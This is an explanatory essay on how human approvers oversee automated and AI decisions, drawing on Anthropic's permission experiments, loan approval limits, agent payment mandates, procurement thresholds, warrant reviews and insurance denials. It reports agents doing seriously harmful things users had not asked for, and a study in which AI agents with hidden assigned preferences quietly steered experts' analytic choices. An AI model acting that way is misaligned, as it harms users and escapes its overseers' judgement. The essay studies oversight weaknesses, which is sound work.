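The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also studying its own product, a week before it began making auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode presumably wasn't blocking everything, because it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

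Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where users' own code was at risk. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. The gap could partly reflect differences in the users, their work or what the safety systems detect.

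Users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. It does suggest that people are willing to refuse when the question is about the whole job and they have a view on it. Most permission requests concern safe, routine commands, and even a very careful user would approve nearly all of those.

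### What the same rate would mean for a lender

As an illustration only, suppose that 3 of the head of credit's 100 cases each month are wrong, and that the head of credit catches 13.6% of them. That is about five of the 36 errors in a year, and in about two months out of three the head of credit would catch none. At the 5% rate from late in the testers' sessions, the head of credit would catch about two a year.

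A lower catch rate also raises the loan value at which the automatic band should end. Under the same assumptions, review saves an average of 0.136% of a loan's value instead of 0.5%, so a £50 review pays for itself only on loans above about £37,000. The lender's £25,000 limit, which was too high for reviewers who catch half of the bad loans, is too low for reviewers like these. Weak approvers are therefore a reason to let software decide more cases alone, unless the lender can make the approvers better.

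The figure may well be different for loans. A permission request interrupts a tester's other work, whereas reading the loan file is the head of credit's job, and that difference probably matters a lot. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of decades of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The head of credit also sees about five files a day, can send for more documents, and may have to explain a default to the board.

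A bad loan can be harder to spot than the testers' command, which anyone who read it carefully could see was dangerous. The loan may depend on an inflated valuation or a forged invoice that the head of credit could miss even after reading every page. The true rate at the lender could be 60% or 6%.

### When both answers are defensible

Many choices in a loan file have no single right answer. A competent analyst could defend valuing a shop's stock at what the owner paid for it or at what it would fetch in a hurried sale. An approver who looks only for mistakes will accept either valuation, even though one may support a much larger loan.

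Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested who really makes such choices when an expert works with an AI agent. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to tell causes from coincidences. Each used Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that participants made during their analysis, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The others were how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the participant's agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and give way if the evidence clearly went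 against it. The participants didn't know that their agent had an assigned preference.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The baseline is 50%, since a coin flip would match a person's own choice about half the time if the agent had no influence. On average, the agent's support raised the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports high agreement on all four choices: 92% on the measure of productivity, 90% on weighting, 82% on the method of comparison and 81% on which farms to include.

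Cornelißen (2026) found in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of them, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

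The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. By then, participants could compare their results with a numerical target for the programme, but those results depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

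Afterwards, just over half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor who questioned them would have heard fluent, relevant reasons and had little cause to suspect that they came from the agent.

None of this shows that the participants made bad choices, because both options were sound. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reasonably points out that accepting a convincing argument doesn't in itself mean giving up your intellectual independence. The 86% therefore measures influence, not the share of an AI's mistakes that experts accept. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect. They used one task with synthetic data and registered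 their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The agent may even have prevented some mistakes. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without it made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 had less experience on average, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the agent.

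Agents favour particular options even when nobody tells them to. In a separate check without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. For a lender, such consistency could be worse than a random preference, because if the software always picks the more generous valuation of stock, the errors won't cancel out across 900 loans. The lender could make such a preference easier to notice by asking the software for the best case against each important choice.

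### Whether experience or rank helps

All 50 participants were trained in the method they were using, but they were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The trial shows that specialist training doesn't prevent this kind of influence, but without novices for comparison, it can't show how much training reduces it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compares levels of experience more directly. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

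| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, the most experienced group misclassified over half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion.

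If the software were right 95% of the time, the inexperienced radiologists would classify about 77% of scans correctly overall and the very experienced ones about 80%, even though the latter would catch more than twice as many of the software's mistakes. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the experienced staff weren't worth their higher salaries.

Other research is less favourable to experts. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally, although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. Most of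 the students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

Knowing more about AI may not help either. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law-school admission questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Most of this research concerns influence in general, and Requarth notes that nobody has yet tracked whether scientists' thinking gradually changes as they use AI in their own field.

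There is much less evidence about whether senior approvers catch more mistakes than junior ones. None of these experiments gave the same flawed file to both. Evidence about human reviewers is also lacking at the companies that build the software. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have probed the automated monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use on their agents, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The case for sending a decision to someone more senior therefore rests mainly on that person's wider powers and any experience that comes with the job.

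A second approver may catch fewer extra mistakes than an organisation expects. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews on a task with automated aids. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation, and just as likely to miss a problem it failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems.

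### Where human judgement improved the result

The most relevant encouraging evidence for lenders is a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. The bank's credit committees relied heavily on "soft" information that is hard to quantify, such as a loan officer's impression of how well the owner runs the business. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar randomly varied whether the committees received a computer-generated credit score with an application.

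With the scores, the committees became more productive and passed fewer decisions up to managers, and the bank's lending became more profitable. Part of the improvement appeared before the committees saw a score. They put in more effort and settled more cases when they knew one was coming, so they must have been making better use of the information they already had. People who expect their judgment to be compared with an independent estimate have a reason to think carefully first. Auditors similarly hope that approvers will be careful if they expect to be questioned.

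The trial also casts some doubt on the idea that difficult cases should go to senior people, because the bank did better when managers were less involved. Some of the cases that used to go to managers may have needed only a little more work from the committee.

However, these committees did more than approve a finished recommendation. The score was one input, and people who knew the borrower still had to put the case together. Software that writes the whole file and proposes the amount leaves an approver with much less to add. Paravisini and Schoar also measured productivity and profit, which don't show how often a committee rejected a wrong score.

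Evidence on whether approvers catch the system's mistakes comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which Green conceded was an exception. Screeners there take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A program shows them a score for the child's risk. For a time, a technical fault caused it to calculate some of the scores from wrong data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

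The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the program, which suggests they took it seriously. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they often resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. This requirement in effect put an approval limit on disagreement, making it harder to refuse a recommendation than to accept it.

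The screeners had other evidence, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. But access to information can't fully explain the contrast with Anthropic's testers, who had the dangerous command in front of them. The screeners were also doing the central part of their job, and a child's safety could depend on it.

The fault was an accident, not a controlled experiment, so the cases with wrong scores may have been easier to judge than the others. A corrected score is also only an estimate of risk, and following it isn't always the right decision. Still, the study is good evidence that people don't simply accept whatever score they see.

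### Whether the prospect of questions makes people check

Defenders of approval limits expect approvers to be more careful if they may later have to explain themselves. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this idea with students who carried out a simulated flight task. They used an automated aid that sometimes gave a wrong instruction or failed to report a problem. Some of the students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards.

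Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The researchers traced missed problems to lapses in attention. Students who followed wrong instructions had failed to take other information into account and believed the aid had better judgement than they did. Following wrong instructions is the error closer to approving a bad loan, and the experiment gives some reason to think that making people answerable can reduce it.

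The result didn't carry over neatly to professionals. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with airline pilots. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers hadn't created that feeling and found the pattern only afterwards. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that hadn't been there, so an approver's own account of what they checked may be unreliable.

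The results may be mixed partly because the kind of questioning matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the wider research, found that people think hardest when they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to someone well informed whose own views they don't know. It also helps if that person has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision rather than about a specific outcome. By that standard, the lender would get little from a head of credit who asks questions only after a default and obviously wants to hear that the team followed the software. The lender would probably get more if the head of credit regularly picked loans at random, including good ones, and asked how the team leader checked them.

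Financial penalties may do little to help approvers catch the system's mistakes. In July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro released the results of five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. According to TecnoAndroid, the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, and people who saw one were much less likely to admit they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what others achieved without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants lacked the file, colleagues and time that a lender could give its staff, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

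A general sense of being watched also seems too vague to help approvers much. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, perhaps because they thought the evaluation was about their coding.

Pistillo and colleagues point to airport security in the United States, where the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how many they spot. American clinical laboratories similarly have to process samples whose contents only the assessor knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to use the same kind of test on the people who authorise their most consequential decisions, by slipping in flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many the approvers override.

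The lender could run such a seeded-error test, but it would need many flawed files for a useful estimate. If the head of credit caught 3 of 20, the estimated catch rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If the head of credit caught 15 of 100, the range would narrow to about 9% to 24%. The three team leaders together handle 900 loans a month, so the lender could test them on 100 planted files much sooner than it could test the head of credit on that many. It would also have to prevent planted loans from being paid out. Because people tend to look harder when they suspect a test, the lender should expect its approvers to catch fewer mistakes in ordinary work than in the test.

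## Whether the size of a decision shows which ones need a person

Approvers can catch mistakes only in the cases they see, and at the invented lender the size of a loan determines who sees it. That makes sense if larger loans need more senior judgement. When all loans are equally likely to be wrong, reviewing one of £400,000 protects 50 times as much money as reviewing one of £8,000. But the largest loans don't account for most of the lending:

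| Who decides | Loans a month | Total lent | Share of lending | If 2% are wrongly approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 9,000 | £72 million | 39% | 180 loans, £1.44 million |
| Team leaders | 900 | £72 million | 39% | 18 loans, £1.44 million |
| Head of credit | 100 | £40 million | 22% | 2 loans, £0.8 million |

A single loan of £1.44 million would go to the head of credit. A software fault that wrongly approves 180 loans of £8,000 each month commits the same amount, but nobody reviews them because each is well below the £25,000 review threshold. If the lender eventually recovers half of the money, it loses £720,000 for each month of faulty approvals. Many bad loans take a year to show up, and by then the fault could have committed more than £17 million.

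The amount is also a poor guide if small loans are more likely to be wrongly approved. Suppose the software wrongly approves 5% of £20,000 loans to new firms but only 0.5% of £150,000 loans to established ones. If a reviewer catches half of these mistakes and saves half the loan each time, a review saves an average of £250 on the smaller loan and about £188 on the larger one. Yet the lender sends the larger loan to a team leader and leaves the smaller one to the software.

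A loan's size measures what the lender could lose, which may have little to do with what the borrower could lose. If software wrongly refuses a shopkeeper an £8,000 loan, the lender loses a little interest, but the shop may close.

### Why one fault can affect thousands of loans

Two loan officers who each misjudge 2% of cases will usually get different cases wrong, perhaps because one was tired and the other liked the borrower. Software applies the same calculation to every case, so if it counts a one-off insurance payout as regular income, it will overrate every borrower who has had one.

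An average error rate can hide this difference. Suppose loan officers make 9,000 decisions a month and wrongly approve a loan in 2% of them, with each mistake independent of the others. In about 19 months out of 20, they will wrongly approve between 154 and 206 loans. Suppose instead that software makes no mistakes in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth a fault causes it to wrongly approve 1,800 loans. The average is 180 a month in both cases, but the software commits £14.4 million in its bad month. A £25,000 limit on single loans does not reduce that figure.

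Human mistakes can repeat too, if everyone follows the same bad manual or earns the same bonus for approvals. Software faults are also easier to fix, because once somebody finds the cause, the lender can search for every affected loan and correct the calculation once. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a person who reads one file may see nothing odd about an £8,000 loan. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated one faulty method across a very large number of modest debts. Some approval rules exempt automated decisions, as American tax law does for penalties that a computer calculates automatically.

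### Limits on the total

The obvious remedy is a cumulative limit, which caps the total a person or program may commit over a period. The lender might let its software lend up to £80 million a month and send every loan after that to a team leader.

This would contain a program that suddenly started approving everyone, but it wouldn't catch the 180 bad loans. They would raise the month's total from £72 million to £73.44 million, which looks like an ordinary busy month. A narrower limit has a better chance of catching them. Suppose the fault affects only newly registered companies, which normally borrow a total of £500,000 a month, and the lender caps that group at £1 million. The bad loans would nearly quadruple the group's borrowing, so the lender would reach the cap about halfway through the month, after roughly £740,000 of bad lending. But the lender would have to choose the right group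 before knowing about the fault.

Cumulative limits also select cases for review by when they arrive. Once the software has used up its allowance, team leaders must review sound loans that it would have approved a week earlier. The automatic band has ten times as many loans as the team leaders' band, so they would soon ask for a higher cap. The lender also needs an accurate running total across every branch and program that draws on the same allowance.

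### Spending limits for AI agents

Companies that let AI agents spend money face the same choice between capping each payment and capping the total. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a "mandate", a digital permission for an agent to buy something while the user is away. AP2's *Payment Mandate* describes an "amount range", which limits each payment, and an optional "budget", which limits the total. The sample mandate has no budget. It allows the agent to pay one merchant up to $200 and expires after an hour.

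The sample also links the payment to a particular order, so the missing budget may do no harm if the agent uses the permission only once. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells the agent not to present another permission until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But the same specification treats an agent as a potential attacker, so this rule is weak protection because a malicious agent could ignore it. A payment provider could refuse a second order only if it kept a record of the first. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* doesn't support dividing one order permission among several checkouts, and warns that any future version would have to prevent duplicate orders.

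A budget depends on the same kind of record, because someone has to add up the earlier payments before allowing the next one. For this reason, Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks agents' permissions, doesn't yet enforce AP2 budgets, though it does record them. An owner who sets a budget therefore needs to know who is tracking the total.

Some agent wallets make it harder to cap single payments without also capping the total. An owner who sets a global limit with Circle, which issues the digital currency USDC, must set caps per transaction, day, week and month. If those caps are $100, $500, $1,500 and $3,000, an agent stuck repeating a $100 payment could lose $500 on the first day and $3,000 in a month. If the agent authorises another program to withdraw money, Circle counts the full authorised amount against the caps straight away. The caps cover only the USDC and its euro equivalent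 that the agent moves through Circle, so the owner needs other controls for anything else the agent can spend.

The effect of a spending limit also depends on whether the company adds up spending by session, day or payee. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets owners cap an agent's spending per session and control the size of single transactions. An agent that may start 20 sessions a day could spend 20 times the session cap, unless the owner also sets a daily limit. Budgets for individual payees leave a similar gap. If an agent may pay each supplier $1,000 a month, adding a supplier lets it spend another $1,000 without anyone raising a limit. Dakota, a payment firm, therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, before an owner can add a payee.

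### Splitting and bunching

People also change the size of a decision to avoid a threshold. Splitting means dividing one commitment into several, such as lending £60,000 as three loans of £20,000 so that the software approves them all. Bunching is an unusual cluster of decisions just below a limit. Splitting, trimming a purchase or adjusting an estimate can all cause bunching.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied bunching after a reform in the Czech Republic. From July 2006, public bodies could invite at least five firms of their choice to bid for a contract below a certain value, instead of holding an open auction. For construction, the threshold was CZK 20 million, about $1 million. The version of the study in Palguta (2016), *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, uses data on more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010.

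The threshold applied to the public body's own estimate, which it made using cost standards that nobody strictly enforced. Bidders could also charge more than the estimate. An official could therefore estimate a job at CZK 19.9 million, invite five favoured firms and pay CZK 21 million.

To measure bunching, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of contracts at each value, leaving out those just below the threshold, and counted how many more contracts fell in that range than the curve predicted. But officials like round numbers, so some contracts would cluster near CZK 20 million without any rule. The researchers therefore preferred to compare the pattern with the one before the reform. In the last CZK 250,000 below the threshold, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. Using the curve, Palguta estimates that officials had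 manipulated about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the simpler procedure.

Officials may have wanted more than a quicker process. Just below the construction threshold, the share of contracts going to firms that could hide their owners roughly tripled. Those firms' prices were also about nine percentage points higher relative to the official estimate. The data don't cover the quality of the work or the administrative costs officials saved, so they can't show how much the public lost overall.

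American evidence suggests a more innocent motive, which is avoiding paperwork. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials could use a simpler procedure with much less paperwork for contracts below a threshold. Contracts clustered just under the original threshold of $100,000 until the government raised it to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year. The cluster then moved to just under $150,000.

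Carril tested whether splitting explained the cluster. The cluster looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given supplier only once that year, and among those that had bought a given product only once. If offices had been splitting purchases, the ones with the most bunching should also have made fewer purchases after the threshold rose, because they no longer needed to split as many, but they made more. Officials seem mostly to have made purchases smaller or abandoned them, and Carril estimates that the higher threshold led to about 4,095 extra contracts a year.

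The heavier rules didn't appear to produce better contracts either. After contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 switched to the simpler procedure, their cost overruns were about a third lower and their delays 7% shorter. These figures measure how smoothly a contract ran, not whether the government bought something useful. The mix of contracts also changed, although Carril argues this explains little of the improvement. As with the monitors in Punjab, a lower limit can add cost without adding much protection.

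Both thresholds determined which procedure officials had to follow, whereas an approval limit determines who has to agree. The temptation to stay below the line is much the same, but whether people give in to it may depend partly on who can hold them to account. In Italian public works, *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation below thresholds by bodies with appointed leaders, but not by those with elected ones.

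The lender can look for bunching by plotting its loans by size and checking for a spike just below £25,000 or £250,000. If it adds up each borrower's loans and applies the limit to the total, it will also catch the three loans of £20,000. It won't catch a £27,000 request that someone has trimmed to £25,000, because the borrower does get less money. Trimming may be a good decision, but if the borrower needed £27,000 to finish a building, the approval limit has made the loan riskier.

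### Limits based on expected harm

If the amount is a poor guide to harm, an organisation can try to estimate the harm directly. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes assessing the risk of each use of AI and matching the human role to that risk. A person would be actively involved in medium- and high-risk decisions but only monitor low-risk ones. The paper's examples include bank loans, but the proposal is conceptual, so it doesn't show whether a risk assessment would identify bad loans better than loan size does.

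In armed forces, the number of civilians that an air strike is likely to endanger can already determine how senior the approving officer must be. In December 2024, a *New York Times* investigation described how Israel had changed these limits immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault* reports that mid-ranking officers gained the authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if they risked killing up to 20 civilians. Previously, officers could risk killing up to five civilians, or in rare cases ten, and for some strikes they had to know that no civilians would be harmed, according to The Jerusalem Post.

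According to Broome Advertiser's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians it put at risk, and its high command approved strikes that endangered as many as 100. Without a daily limit, mid-ranking officers could approve ten strikes that each endangered 20 civilians, 200 in total, without a more senior officer's consent to any of them. The commanders who raised the limit for each strike therefore made a much larger decision than any officer who acted within it.

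The estimate that determined who approved a strike was open to doubt. Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the military often estimated civilian harm with a "crude statistical model" based mainly on mobile phone use. Suppose such a model is equally likely to give half the true figure or one and a half times it. A strike that endangers 30 civilians will then appear to endanger either 15 or 45, so half the time it will go to an officer whose limit is 20. In those cases, the senior officer who should have judged the strike won't know that the wrong officer approved it.

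Comparing estimates with actual deaths could reveal this kind of error. But the *Times* found that the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes or to punish officers for wrongdoing, according to The Jerusalem Post. Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That count doesn't show how many deaths officers had expected, which only the military's records could show.

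The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reports that the Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said that it used lawful means and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. A senior officer told the *Times* anonymously that military leaders believed Israel faced an existential threat. Firstpost reports that the military also halved the limit for strikes on low-level targets from November 2023. These accounts all rest on the same investigation, though its reporters interviewed more than 100 people, including senior military officials. The military's reply addresses whether the limits were justified but not the criticism of the estimates. Even under a lawful limit, a strike goes to the wrong officer if the estimate is badly wrong.

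### Why defenders prefer the amount

Defenders of ordinary approval limits can cite these estimates as a reason to keep basing limits on the amount of money. The amount is a crude measure of risk, but anyone can check it against the bank statement. Borrowers also have less reason to manipulate it. To avoid needing the head of credit's approval, a borrower who wants £260,000 has to accept at least £10,000 less, whereas a more favourable risk score costs the borrower nothing and may get them a lower interest rate.

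The Czech results partly support this. Officials there manipulated estimates, which are easier to adjust than the price on a signed contract. Bunching increased least for goods, which Palguta attributes to how easily their prices can be compared. Even so, the number of goods contracts just below the threshold more than doubled. Carril's officials also seem to have changed real purchases to stay under the limit, even though this meant buying less than they wanted. Neither study compared amounts with risk scores, so it is plausible but unproven that scores are easier to manipulate. Canadian departments do have an opportunity to manipulate their impact levels, since their own answers help set them.

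The lender could use both the amount and the risk score. The amount would set the lowest rank that may approve a loan, and the score could send the loan to a higher rank but never to a lower one. A £20,000 loan with a worrying score would go to a team leader, while a £260,000 loan would go to the head of credit however safe it looked. If the score underestimated a borrower's risk, the loan would still get at least the review that its amount requires.

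If the score sends 5% of the small loans to the team leaders, they will receive another 450 files a month, a 50% increase. With the same three people, the time available for each loan will fall from about half an hour to 20 minutes.

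## How approval turns into rubber-stamping

Few approvers set out to rubber-stamp cases, and they are more likely to slip into it through small cuts in review time. Each cut seems sensible and barely shows in the lender's records. For example, a team leader who has 20 minutes to review a loan instead of half an hour can still read the documents that matter most.

### When careful checking finds nothing

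Suppose again that 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong and a careful team leader catches half of those. The team leader would then refuse about three cases in a month of 300. In any run of 50 cases, careful checking has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. A team leader who skips the bank statements therefore saves time the same day and will probably see no ill effects for months.

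If the team leader stops checking altogether, the approval rate rises from 99% to 100%. A manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the software.

Judges who approve search warrants get even less feedback. In the United States, a police officer who wants a warrant writes a sworn statement, and a judge decides whether it gives enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 applications that police in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually. After allowing for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at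 least half of the approved warrants.

The approval rate alone would be weak evidence, because officers have little reason to submit applications they expect a judge to refuse, and the legal standard is fairly low. The review times are stronger evidence. Some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the study found that some judges spent less than a minute on half of their warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean every judge rubber-stamps. Members of Utah's judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026).

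No software recommended these warrants, and reviews were already short before applications became electronic. In 84 warrant proceedings observed in American cities for a 1985 study, the median time was two minutes and 12 seconds. But software may change which applications judges receive. Tech Policy Press argues that having to go and see a judge used to discourage weak applications, and that electronic systems have removed that inconvenience. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, but it applies just as well to software that can prepare a loan file in seconds.

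### More cases for the same approvers

Team leaders usually have other work, such as managing staff and meeting borrowers. A leader with 50 hours a month for approvals can give each of 300 cases ten minutes. If the software then doubles the number of cases and the lender hires nobody, each case gets five minutes.

The lender's monthly report would show 600 decisions per team leader instead of 300, which looks as if productivity has doubled. Unless the system also records how long each file stayed open, readers can't tell a five-minute approval from a ten-minute one.

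Something close to this happened at the software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. A colleague normally reviews a change before it joins the shared code, much as a team leader reviews a loan. By April 2026, each developer was producing about twice as many changes, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The total number of changes had more than tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

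| Approximate share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give. But good code may need no comment even after a careful reading, so these figures don't show how many reviewers had stopped reading. Reviewers also seem to have taken some extra care with AI's work. Compared with similar changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

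*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in open-source AI projects. About 80% of changes without identifiable AI involvement received a human review throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, although the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change. A project that recorded only whether someone had reviewed each change would miss this decline.

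### When approving takes a click and refusing takes a page

If a team leader at the invented lender needs half an hour to write the reasons for a refusal, each refusal takes as long as three other cases at ten minutes each, or six at five minutes. So when the time per case is cut, each refusal displaces more cases, and the team leader has less time to find a reason to refuse. They will still refuse an obvious fraud, but they will probably approve a file that merely looks odd.

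The record then contains a page of reasons for each refusal but only a name and a time for each approval. It doesn't include any doubts that the team leader didn't pursue.

The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups in Utah wanted judges to explain in writing why they approved each warrant, so that approval would take more work. This would slow down hasty approvals, but perhaps not for long, because a judge could reuse a standard paragraph and software can now draft a new one for every case.

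The American health insurer Cigna reportedly made it extremely easy for its doctors to approve automated recommendations to deny patients' claims. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PXDX, which compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system flags the claim and a company doctor signs the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records.

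At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 150 doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even working full time on nothing else, that doctor could have spent only about ten seconds on each claim.

Cigna's own estimates suggest that denying small claims would save money only if doctors spent very little time reviewing them. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, which is less than the cost of processing an ordinary denial.

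Cigna had previously paid for the nerve test without looking at patients' files, so the earlier arrangement was no more careful, but its mistakes favoured the patient. The software gave Cigna a cheap way to refuse payment, and the doctor's signature made the refusal look like a medical judgement. A patient who received the letter could not tell how long the doctor had spent on the case.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment.

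In a proposed class action in California, patients accuse Cigna's doctors of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed. The judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that August, and the court had yet to decide whether the reviews were adequate.

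### When delays show and mistakes don't

A team leader who delays a loan decision for two days will hear about it from the borrower, but one who approves a bad loan in five minutes may hear nothing for a year and may have another job by then. The monitors in Punjab could delay payments with few consequences for themselves. A target for speed could reduce such delays, but it also rewards approvers who don't read the file, and the lender's record will show that they decided every case on time.

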